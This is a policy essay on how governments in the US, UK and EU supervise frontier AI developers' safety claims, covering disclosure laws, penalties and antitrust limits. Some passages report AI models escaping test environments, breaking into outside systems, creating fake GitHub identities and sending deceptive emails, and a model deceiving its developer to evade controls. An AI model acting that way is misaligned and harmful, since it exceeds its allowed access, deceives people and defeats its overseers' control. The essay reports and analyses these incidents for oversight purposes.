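The format of a test can change what a reader concludes from the results. OpenAI tested o3 on laboratory troubleshooting by having it pick one correct answer to each question. It scored 59 percent, the same as the earlier o1, so the model seemed not to have improved. SecureBio later ran a harder version, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI had not concealed anything, since it disclosed the format it used and SecureBio had not yet published the one it recommended. But to interpret OpenAI's result,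 a reader would have needed to know that the easier format might be saturated.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. This comparison needs care because the experts had answered the harder version of one test. Anthropic's report included a private benchmark of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only the recall of facts.

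All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the scoring took judgment, although two people usually scored each test independently and the companies could object. The reports also predate the standard, and developers have released several generations of models since. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which gives little reason to assume that openness has improved. However, the index covers much more than safety, and its questions and the companies it graded changed between the two editions.

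### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 made some disclosure compulsory from 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A risk is catastrophic under the law if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't prescribe tests, thresholds or margins of error, so a developer could comply and still omit most of what STREAM recommends.

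Some information goes only to the state. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, so the public has no right to learn what a developer found in a model it never released. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027.

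A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. That is far broader than what Anthropic may ask METR to remove. The developer must describe the kind of material it removed and its reasons, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous channel for internal reports. The law covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. It does not list private evaluators, so an OpenAI researcher who told METR about a hidden result would probably have to look for protection elsewhere, even though METR might understand the result better than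 the attorney general would. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a simple improvement.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and a substantially rewritten one in March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the new version closely tracks SB 53 in many respects but adds duties such as disclosing who owns the developer. It also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

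In New York, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Hochul's approval memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counts the 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If the state reads the deadline that way, a developer could gain time by investigating slowly. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that the final law has neither the third-party audits nor the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

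Both states largely let developers write the framework they must then follow. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Brittney Gallagher, whose group the Midas Project tracks changes to safety policies, describes how Anthropic used this freedom. Just before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher says this framework attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels, and she considers it much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. If she is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the more detailed policy without violating its legal duty to follow the compliance framework.

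It is also hard to show that a company has violated a vague framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics said that under the company's own rules, the model's cyber abilities should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. Gallagher points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before release.

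### What an accuser would have to prove

In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". That claim would be hard to disprove in court. Some people would call a risk of one in a thousand low and others a risk of one in twenty, and at either level a year would probably pass without a catastrophe. An accuser would do better to challenge the basis for the claim, for instance with an internal message in which staff put the risk much higher, or with a failed test that the card left out.

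California's attorney general could sue under SB 53, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption rightly protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect an evaluator who wanted the model to pass and sincerely accepted a convenient explanation for a bad score, unless the state can show that accepting it was unreasonable.

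The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive statements even when a company made them voluntarily. Under its long-standing policy, it must show that a statement is likely to mislead people who act reasonably, and that it is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. For a factual claim, the FTC can demand the evidence the company had when it made the claim, and it treats a claim made without a reasonable basis as deceptive. A company that advertised its model as "low risk" would therefore need tests to support the phrase.

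Materiality could be harder to prove. Customers mostly choose a model for its price and abilities, and few read system cards, so the FTC might struggle to show that a sentence about biological weapons deep in a 200-page document affected what anyone bought. Vague promises are another problem. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, observes that public pledges such as the White House Accord could give the FTC something to enforce, but asks who would decide whether a company's internal controls are "robust".

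To win a lawsuit over a claim in a system card, investors would generally have to prove that it was materially false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless, and that they relied on it and lost money as a result. This is harder if the claim is an opinion, as "low risk" probably is. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a company's registration statement, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't believe it, or if leaving out facts about its basis would mislead a reasonable investor. A company might mislead investors by omission if it called a risk low without mentioning that staff had abandoned the most relevant test.

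Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. People who buy shares in such an offering do not have to prove intent if the registration statement is materially false. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned in the statement that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify capabilities that should be restricted. Such warnings make it harder for investors to claim that they were misled, but courts have refused to let companies describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility.

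A false safety claim would be less useful to victims of a catastrophe. To prove fraud, they would have to show that they relied on the claim, and someone who catches an engineered disease has almost certainly never read a system card. They could sue for negligence and use the system card as evidence of what the developer knew, but they would have to prove that the model contributed to the attack. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the act gives private parties no right to sue, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

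State consumer laws may be more practical. On 14 October, eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they accuse the company of misleading users about the adequacy of its safety testing. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that they want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI defends its safeguards, and no court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The suits focus on harm to children and other vulnerable users, which is easier to connect to a chatbot than a pandemic would be.

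### The FTC's inquiry

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. The inquiry followed incidents in which the companies' models entered outside systems.

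In mid-October, the FTC sent each company a demand for information that ran to more than 50 pages. The agency asked for marketing materials and for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which it can use to compare what a company told the public with what its staff knew. Outsiders can't make that comparison from a system card alone.

On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. By 4 November, it had announced no legal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic told prospective investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, though an investigation is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

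The inquiry also covers METR, which investigated incidents at both companies. An evaluator should have to answer for its own false statements. But METR is much smaller than the developers, so a demand as long as the ones they received would take up a much larger share of its capacity. Smaller evaluators might decide that studying incidents isn't worth the trouble.

### How large a penalty would have to be

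A developer that cares only about money will avoid a false claim if the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from the false claim*

Suppose a developer can avoid a delay costing $100 million by falsely reporting that its model is safe, and that it has a 20 percent chance of getting caught. For the false report to be unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed $500 million ($100 million ÷ 0.2). The table compares that figure with the maximum penalties under the two state laws.

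| Law | Maximum penalty | Largest gain one first violation would deter, at 20% detection | Violations needed to exceed $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $200,000 | 501 |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $200,000 | 168 |
| RAISE Act, as first signed | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $2 million | 18 |

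Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes and $100 million in just over a day. $100 million is therefore a conservative guess at the cost of a long delay, even though Anthropic would keep selling its older models in the meantime.

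Gallagher makes a similar complaint, comparing SB 53's $1 million maximum penalty with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. It is better to compare the penalty with what the company gains from the false claim, because even a very rich company has no financial reason to lie when the lie earns it nothing. A penalty linked to that gain would also be fairer to small developers than a very large fixed sum.

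Other laws could impose larger penalties. California's general law against unfair business practices allows up to $2,500 per violation, so a court that counted 200,000 misled customers as separate violations could impose $500 million. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the states sued after Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims about children's safety. The European Union ties its maximum fines to a company's worldwide turnover. The FTC, however, usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It normally has to obtain an order and wait for the company to break it, as Facebook did before paying $5 billion in 2019.

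A developer caught lying would also lose customers, employees and investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic's value is expected to top $1 trillion. At that value, a 0.05 percent fall would cost shareholders $500 million, as much as the penalty in the example. The risk of such a loss may deter lies better than SB 53 does, if investors care about the lie. They might not if the false claim had helped the company release a profitable model early.

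Better detection reduces the penalty needed to deter a false claim. If whistleblowers and independent reviewers raised the chance of getting caught from 20 to 50 percent, a penalty above $200 million would be enough to outweigh a $100 million gain. A $1 million fine would be too small even if detection were certain. For a claim about novel weapons, the chance of detection could be far below 20 percent, because a wrong finding may never be discovered. At 1 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion.

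### Dangerous details, trade secrets and silence

The risk of helping someone build a weapon is a good reason to withhold particular questions, answers and elicitation methods, but it hardly applies to the number of questions or the margin of error. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the hazardous details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print its statement in the report. The statement's value depends on the third party's independence, so a developer should not be free to choose a friendly reviewer. Developers can also publish an example question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done.

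Developers also have real trade secrets, and a full account of their elicitation methods would be useful to competitors. A regulator can see the complete document while the public sees a redacted one. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for their redactions, but those reasons do little good if nobody checks whether they are true. A regulator could inspect a random sample of redactions, much as technicians in Gujarat repeated a sample of the auditors' measurements.

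The harder objection is that liability could make developers say less. Suppose an honest developer faces a 2 percent chance that a court will wrongly fine it $500 million over a safety claim. The claim then has an expected cost of $10 million, and the developer may prefer to publish something too vague to be false. If Gallagher has described Anthropic's separate compliance framework correctly, it suggests that this worry is realistic.

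Legislators can reduce the problem by making specific disclosures compulsory, so that a developer gains nothing by staying silent. They can also reserve the largest penalties for false statements of fact, such as how many times a company ran a test or whether it left out the worst run, which its records should show. Whether the results justify calling a risk "low" is a matter of judgment, and a developer that reports the facts fully, so that readers can judge for themselves, should have wide protection if its judgment turns out to be wrong.

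Liability could also make developers test less, since a company can't be held liable for hiding a bad result it never obtained. Negligence law partly counters this, because a court may find that a careful developer would have run the test. But few developers will be sued over a skipped test unless the model later causes harm. Legislators could instead require a minimum set of tests, but models would soon score near the maximum on some of them, and a public body with enough expertise would have to keep replacing them.

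## State supervision of self-assessment

Governments supervised companies' own safety rules long before AI. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the best-known account of how to do this. It proposes enforced self-regulation, in which the government orders each company to write safety rules suited to its business. A public agency hears comments from outside groups, then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. The company's compliance staff enforce the rules day to day, and government inspectors check that those staff are competent and independent. Breaking an approved rule is an offense.

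Under this system, Anthropic could still have drafted its CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, but it would have needed an agency's approval when it later narrowed the wording.

Ayres and Braithwaite arranged the agency's responses to misconduct in a pyramid. The agency starts with persuasion. If the company defies it, the agency moves up through warnings, fines and criminal charges to revoking the company's license, and it moves back down when the company cooperates. Most disputes should end near the bottom because both sides know the agency can impose harsher penalties. The agency also needs the middle steps, because a company knows that an agency whose only sanction is to close it will rarely dare to do so.

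A supervisor therefore needs information, because it can't judge rules or results that it hasn't seen, and enough expertise to tell a demanding threshold from an easy one. It also needs the power to overrule the company, and the company must believe that it is willing to use that power. Willingness can be added to the earlier formula for deterring a false safety claim:

*chance of detection × chance that the authority acts × penalty > gain from the false claim*

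If a false claim would gain $100 million and has a 20 percent chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed $500 million to deter it, provided the authority acts on every false claim it detects. If the authority acts on only half of them, the penalty must exceed $1 billion.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 does not give these powers to any public body. President Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The National Law Review describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and misalignment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An external auditor then does its own check, and an independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that management fixes any problems.

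Every layer of oversight is part of the company or works for it. No government agency supervises the arrangement, and the Accord sets no penalty for ignoring it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord also doesn't specify who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test, whether anyone outside the company will read the report, or what the directors must do about a serious problem. The auditor checks whether the controls work as the company intended, so a company that tolerates too much danger could still get a favorable report.

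The Cato Institute sees advantages in this looseness. Developers can hire a specialist auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and an audit on file would help a court tell recklessness from an honest accident. But the institute also notes that a new developer that never signed the Accord could ignore it.

On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies may therefore hire auditors a month before the standards are in place. They also "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January.

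### Executive Order 14409, on paper and in practice

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, to use classified tests to decide how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. Section 3(c) bars officials from using these provisions to require a license or advance approval.

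On paper, the government can examine a model only if the developer agrees, and the order gives it no power to stop a release. The threshold covers only cyber abilities, so Anthropic's finding on novel biological weapons falls outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

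The government agreed on a framework with the leading companies in early August but didn't publish it. Citing people familiar with the discussions, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and a mixed group of officials will review it. Until then, the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. If officials enforce this limit, it would address a danger that most American rules neglect, which is what a company does with a model before releasing it.

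Dean Ball, whose plan for voluntary certification appears above, argued in June that the order had really created compulsory licensing. He gave two examples in *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay with a disclaimer that it does not represent OpenAI's views. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He predicted that officials would refuse every request for a general release until they had a safety standard.

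The Congressional Research Service confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, but treats this as separate from the order. The Cato Institute describes the restriction as a de facto ban through export controls. Ball was right that developers could not count on being free to release a powerful model, but the government appears to have relied on other powers. His prediction did not hold for long, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 for general use and Opus 5.5 in September. Officials may have settled on a standard by then, but outsiders can't tell because the framework is secret.

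Even so, a company that has just seen the government suspend a competitor's product will think carefully before refusing a "voluntary" review. On Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, the federal government has persuasion at the bottom, a ban at the top, and very little designed for AI in between.

### What government testers may see, publish and block

The United States also has a specialist testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the Department of Commerce. In May 2026 it added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. As the Congressional Research Service points out, they did not require anyone to tell the public about the tests.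 CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, whose weights it can download without permission.

CAISI works by agreement and can't block a release. Hatheway also doubts CAISI's independence because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. If CAISI found that Opus 5.5 had crossed CB-2, it could tell Anthropic and other officials, but any further action would be up to them.

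Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release either, but it publishes more of what it finds. In July 2026 it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and sent deceptive emails. The institute published these findings and named both models.

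The British tests show that a public body can obtain a version of a model that reveals more than the one customers use, and can report unflattering results and still keep some cooperation. They also show that government testers make some of the same mistakes as developers. The institute had not expected the models to leave the test environment for real targets, and it is now building network controls and live monitoring to catch this sooner.

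### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* explains that the delay allows time to build auditing expertise. By promising auditors customers by a fixed date, Illinois offers one answer to California's standoff over audits and auditors.

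The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Each must publish a safety framework, update it annually and cover the risks from models it uses only internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the law also sets rules on the auditors' access and on how developers report, keep and publish audit results.

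SB 315 resembles enforced self-regulation, except that no official can send back a weak framework. The developer writes the framework, and an outside auditor checks compliance. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These maximums match New York's and would deter violations just as little. The audits could still help by making violations more likely to be detected, unless Congress overrides the audit requirement first, as the FRONTIER Act would.

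### Europe's Code of Practice and AI Office

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. Each signatory writes its own safety framework and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It also sends the office a report on each model's risks when it releases the model. The Commission states in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant providers have signed.

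Signatories must test each model for systemic risks and also have independent external evaluators test it. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough access, information and time, and may not store or analyze their test runs without permission.

There are two exceptions. Under the first, a company may skip the external evaluation if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. To show this, the company must find that the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error, and know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. This is a stricter version of the comparison Anthropic made between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Under the Code, Opus 5.5 would not qualify if it scored meaningfully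 higher on even one relevant test, even if the two models differed "only modestly".

The company may also go ahead if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't appoint one. The Code gives an open call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, since qualified evaluators are scarce, but a company could use it to avoid scrutiny by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept. To prevent this, the AI Office would have to examine the terms as well as the search.

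ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described external testing as an obligation under the AI Act itself. The Act's article on systemic risk is less specific. It requires providers to evaluate and adversarially test their models, but the detailed rule on external testing is in the Code. A company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that rigorous internal testing is enough, though it would have to persuade the AI Office.

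Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had a pyramid of responses similar to the one Ayres and Braithwaite described. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". If these fail, it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and require the provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can make the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, refusing a request for information is itself punishable, so a provider can't safely hide a bad result by declining to answer.

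If Anthropic earns only as much in the second half of 2026 as in the first, the maximum fine of 3 percent of the year's turnover will be about $978 million. No American penalty designed for AI comes close to that. In the earlier example, the Commission could deter the $100 million lie by imposing the maximum fine on slightly more than half of the false claims it detected. It would have to be willing to do so, because fining only one in five would not deter the lie.

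### What governments have enforced so far

The AI Office began its new role quietly. In July, a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the first recorded autonomous AI intrusion (Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

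In October, the office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask about their security, external evaluations and monitoring, after their models had broken into outside systems. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the office acted on the advice of its scientific panel, whose members include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary statements inadequate. It was not publicly known whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions, and the office had found no breach.

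On 6 November, the office sent both companies more specific questions, including how many incidents had happened and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, in which case even an honest answer will be incomplete.

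A legal dispute may come first. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest the AI Act's reach because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official replied that the Act doesn't apply during testing but does once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. If the companies win this argument, the AI Office will have little authority over a dangerous model until its developer decides to sell it.

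On 4 December, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly before the end of the month (Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026)). In four months with its new powers, the AI Office had escalated from dialogue to questions, and the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall.

In the United States, the strongest action so far is the suspension of Fable, which the government carried out without public criteria. The FTC's inquiry had not led to a case by early November. Illinois has nothing to enforce before 2027.

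The table arranges the regimes roughly from the weakest formal power to the strongest.

| Regime | Information | Expertise | Power to overrule | Willingness shown by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Whatever the companies share | No public body assigned | None | Dates agreed for the companies' own controls |
| CAISI | Models that companies agree to share | Specialists, but doubts about staffing | None | Tests by agreement |
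| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies agree to share, some with safeguards off | Specialist public testers | None | Publishes unflattering results |
| Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days with a covered model, by agreement | NSA on cyber, unclear elsewhere | None in the order, but the government has used other powers | Suspended Fable |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frameworks and incident reports, with audits from 2028 | Depends on the auditors | Fines up to $3 million, no approval of frameworks | Not yet in force |
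| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | Scientific panel, but doubts about staffing | Can require changes, restrict, recall and fine | Questions, with formal proceedings reportedly planned |

### Objections to supervision

Critics doubt that governments know enough to supervise AI. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into companies. Ball wrote that officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that much of the remaining staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain judged the EU AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

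However, a supervisor can check a test without being able to build the model. A government may even know more than the developer about biological weapons. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no private company can replicate. OpenAI has an interest in praising federal expertise because it prefers one federal framework to many state ones, but its point is a good one. Government weapons scientists are better placed than Anthropic to test the assumption about scarce talent behind the company's CB-2 threshold. The AI Office can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

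Developers may also capture their supervisor, so that it serves them instead of the public. The history of Executive Order 14409 gives some reason to worry. Trump postponed a broader version in May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to Nolan's source, only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework in August. A supervisor can also come to depend on a company's own staff for its judgments, as the American aviation regulator did with Boeing.

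Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was to give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat at the negotiations and the right to go to court if the regulator failed to act. Sharing that information is difficult when it concerns weapons. A government could instead clear a few outside experts to read the full evaluations and let them say publicly whether they agree with its decision. Their statements would not expose every favor done to a developer, but they would be harder to hide than a briefing for a handful of companies.

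Ball's main concern is delay. A developer recovers much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of review is expensive. He also argues that companies need real customers to learn how to adjust their safeguards. The biology filters on Opus 5.5 are evidence for this, since they were changed to stop blocking many legitimate questions only after the model's release.

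A government can limit the delay by reviewing only some models. In the worked example, an honest developer flags one model in eight. If only those models had to wait 30 days, the average delay would be less than four days. A dishonest developer would then have another reason not to flag anything, so the government should also review some unflagged models at random. If it reviewed one in ten of them, the average delay would rise to about six days. A fixed deadline would also limit the delay, although an understaffed agency might let a dangerous model through when the time ran out.

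The objection that officials may use safety as a pretext is harder to answer. A government that can block a model for secret reasons can punish a company for criticizing it, or favor a competitor. The Cato Institute points to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a sign of how easily such power could be abused. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the August framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objects to the secrecy because the public can't see what companies have agreed to.

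The usual protections are published criteria, written reasons and an appeal to a court. Companies fined under the AI Act can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, but Executive Order 14409 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Some details of a cyber threshold may need to stay secret, but the government could publish the kinds of harm it considers, who makes the decision and how a developer can contest it. Representative Lori Trahan wants to move the work to a civilian agency for this reason.

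Public criteria would also strengthen the government's claim to decide how much risk is acceptable. An elected government has a much better claim than a company selling the model, and OpenAI's blueprint also says that such choices belong to democratic processes. But voters can't hold officials to a threshold they aren't allowed to read. The NSA's threshold may be stricter and better informed than anything Anthropic or OpenAI would choose, but people outside the government would have to take that on trust.

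## Antitrust law and agreements among developers on safety standards

Competing developers could also write a safety threshold together. No company could then loosen it alone, as Anthropic did with its own threshold when it narrowed CB-2, and none would lose customers to a less careful rival by respecting it. But antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on, because customers are usually better off when companies have to compete for them.

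In 1988, the US Supreme Court called agreement on a product standard "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products". For example, if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agree to keep any model above CB-2 off the market until it has certain safeguards, customers can't get such a model without those safeguards from any of the three.

Suppose six more weeks of testing would save a developer $50 million in accidents and repairs. If it delays alone, it loses $100 million as customers switch to rivals, so it doesn't delay. If its rivals agree to delay too, it loses only $20 million, so they all do the testing. The agreement works because customers can't switch to a faster rival, but antitrust law exists to protect their freedom to switch.

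Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". It doesn't apply to a company acting alone. If Anthropic decided on its own to postpone training its next model, and OpenAI decided on its own to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, neither company violated Section 1.

### The two tests

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by one of two tests. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these tests to AI developers. One of these, the per se rule, covers agreements that almost always harm competition, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts find these agreements illegal without considering whether they had benefits, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes.

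The rule of reason covers most other agreements. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for instance by raising prices or reducing choice. The companies can then show that the agreement also benefits competition. Even if they do, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue over agreements that violate antitrust law, and private customers can collect three times their losses. Suppose four developers illegally agree to hold back new models for six weeks, and each of 30 million subscribers loses $3 worth of service. The losses total $90 million, so the subscribers could collect $270 million, all of it from any one of the four developers.

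In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defense that developers would naturally offer for a safety agreement, that unrestrained competition is dangerous. The society forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court held that judges applying the rule of reason may weigh an agreement's effects on competition, but not whether competition itself is good. It called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The Court also said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the act, though it acknowledged that competition in professional services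 may work differently.

Safety can still help justify an agreement among developers when customers want it but can't judge it for themselves. A hospital can't easily tell which model is most likely to leak patients' records. A common test would help it choose and give developers a reason to compete on security. Protection against a pandemic is much harder to describe as a benefit to competition, because most of the people it protects aren't customers. An agreement to prevent a catastrophe may therefore have a weaker antitrust defense than one to protect customers' data.

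Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders. This is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it may not persuade a judge. The Court ruled against the engineers' society knowing that most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer.

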